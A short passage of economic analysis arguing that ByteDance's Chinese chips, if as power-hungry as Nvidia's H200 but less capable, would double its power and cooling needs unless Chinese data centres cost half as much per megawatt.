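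If each Chinese chip draws as much power as an H200, ByteDance also needs twice the power supply and cooling for the same amount of computing. Data centres would have to cost half as much per megawatt in China to cancel that out. Cheap power and land would help more if ByteDance's chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, or if it could connect them sooner than its US rivals can.
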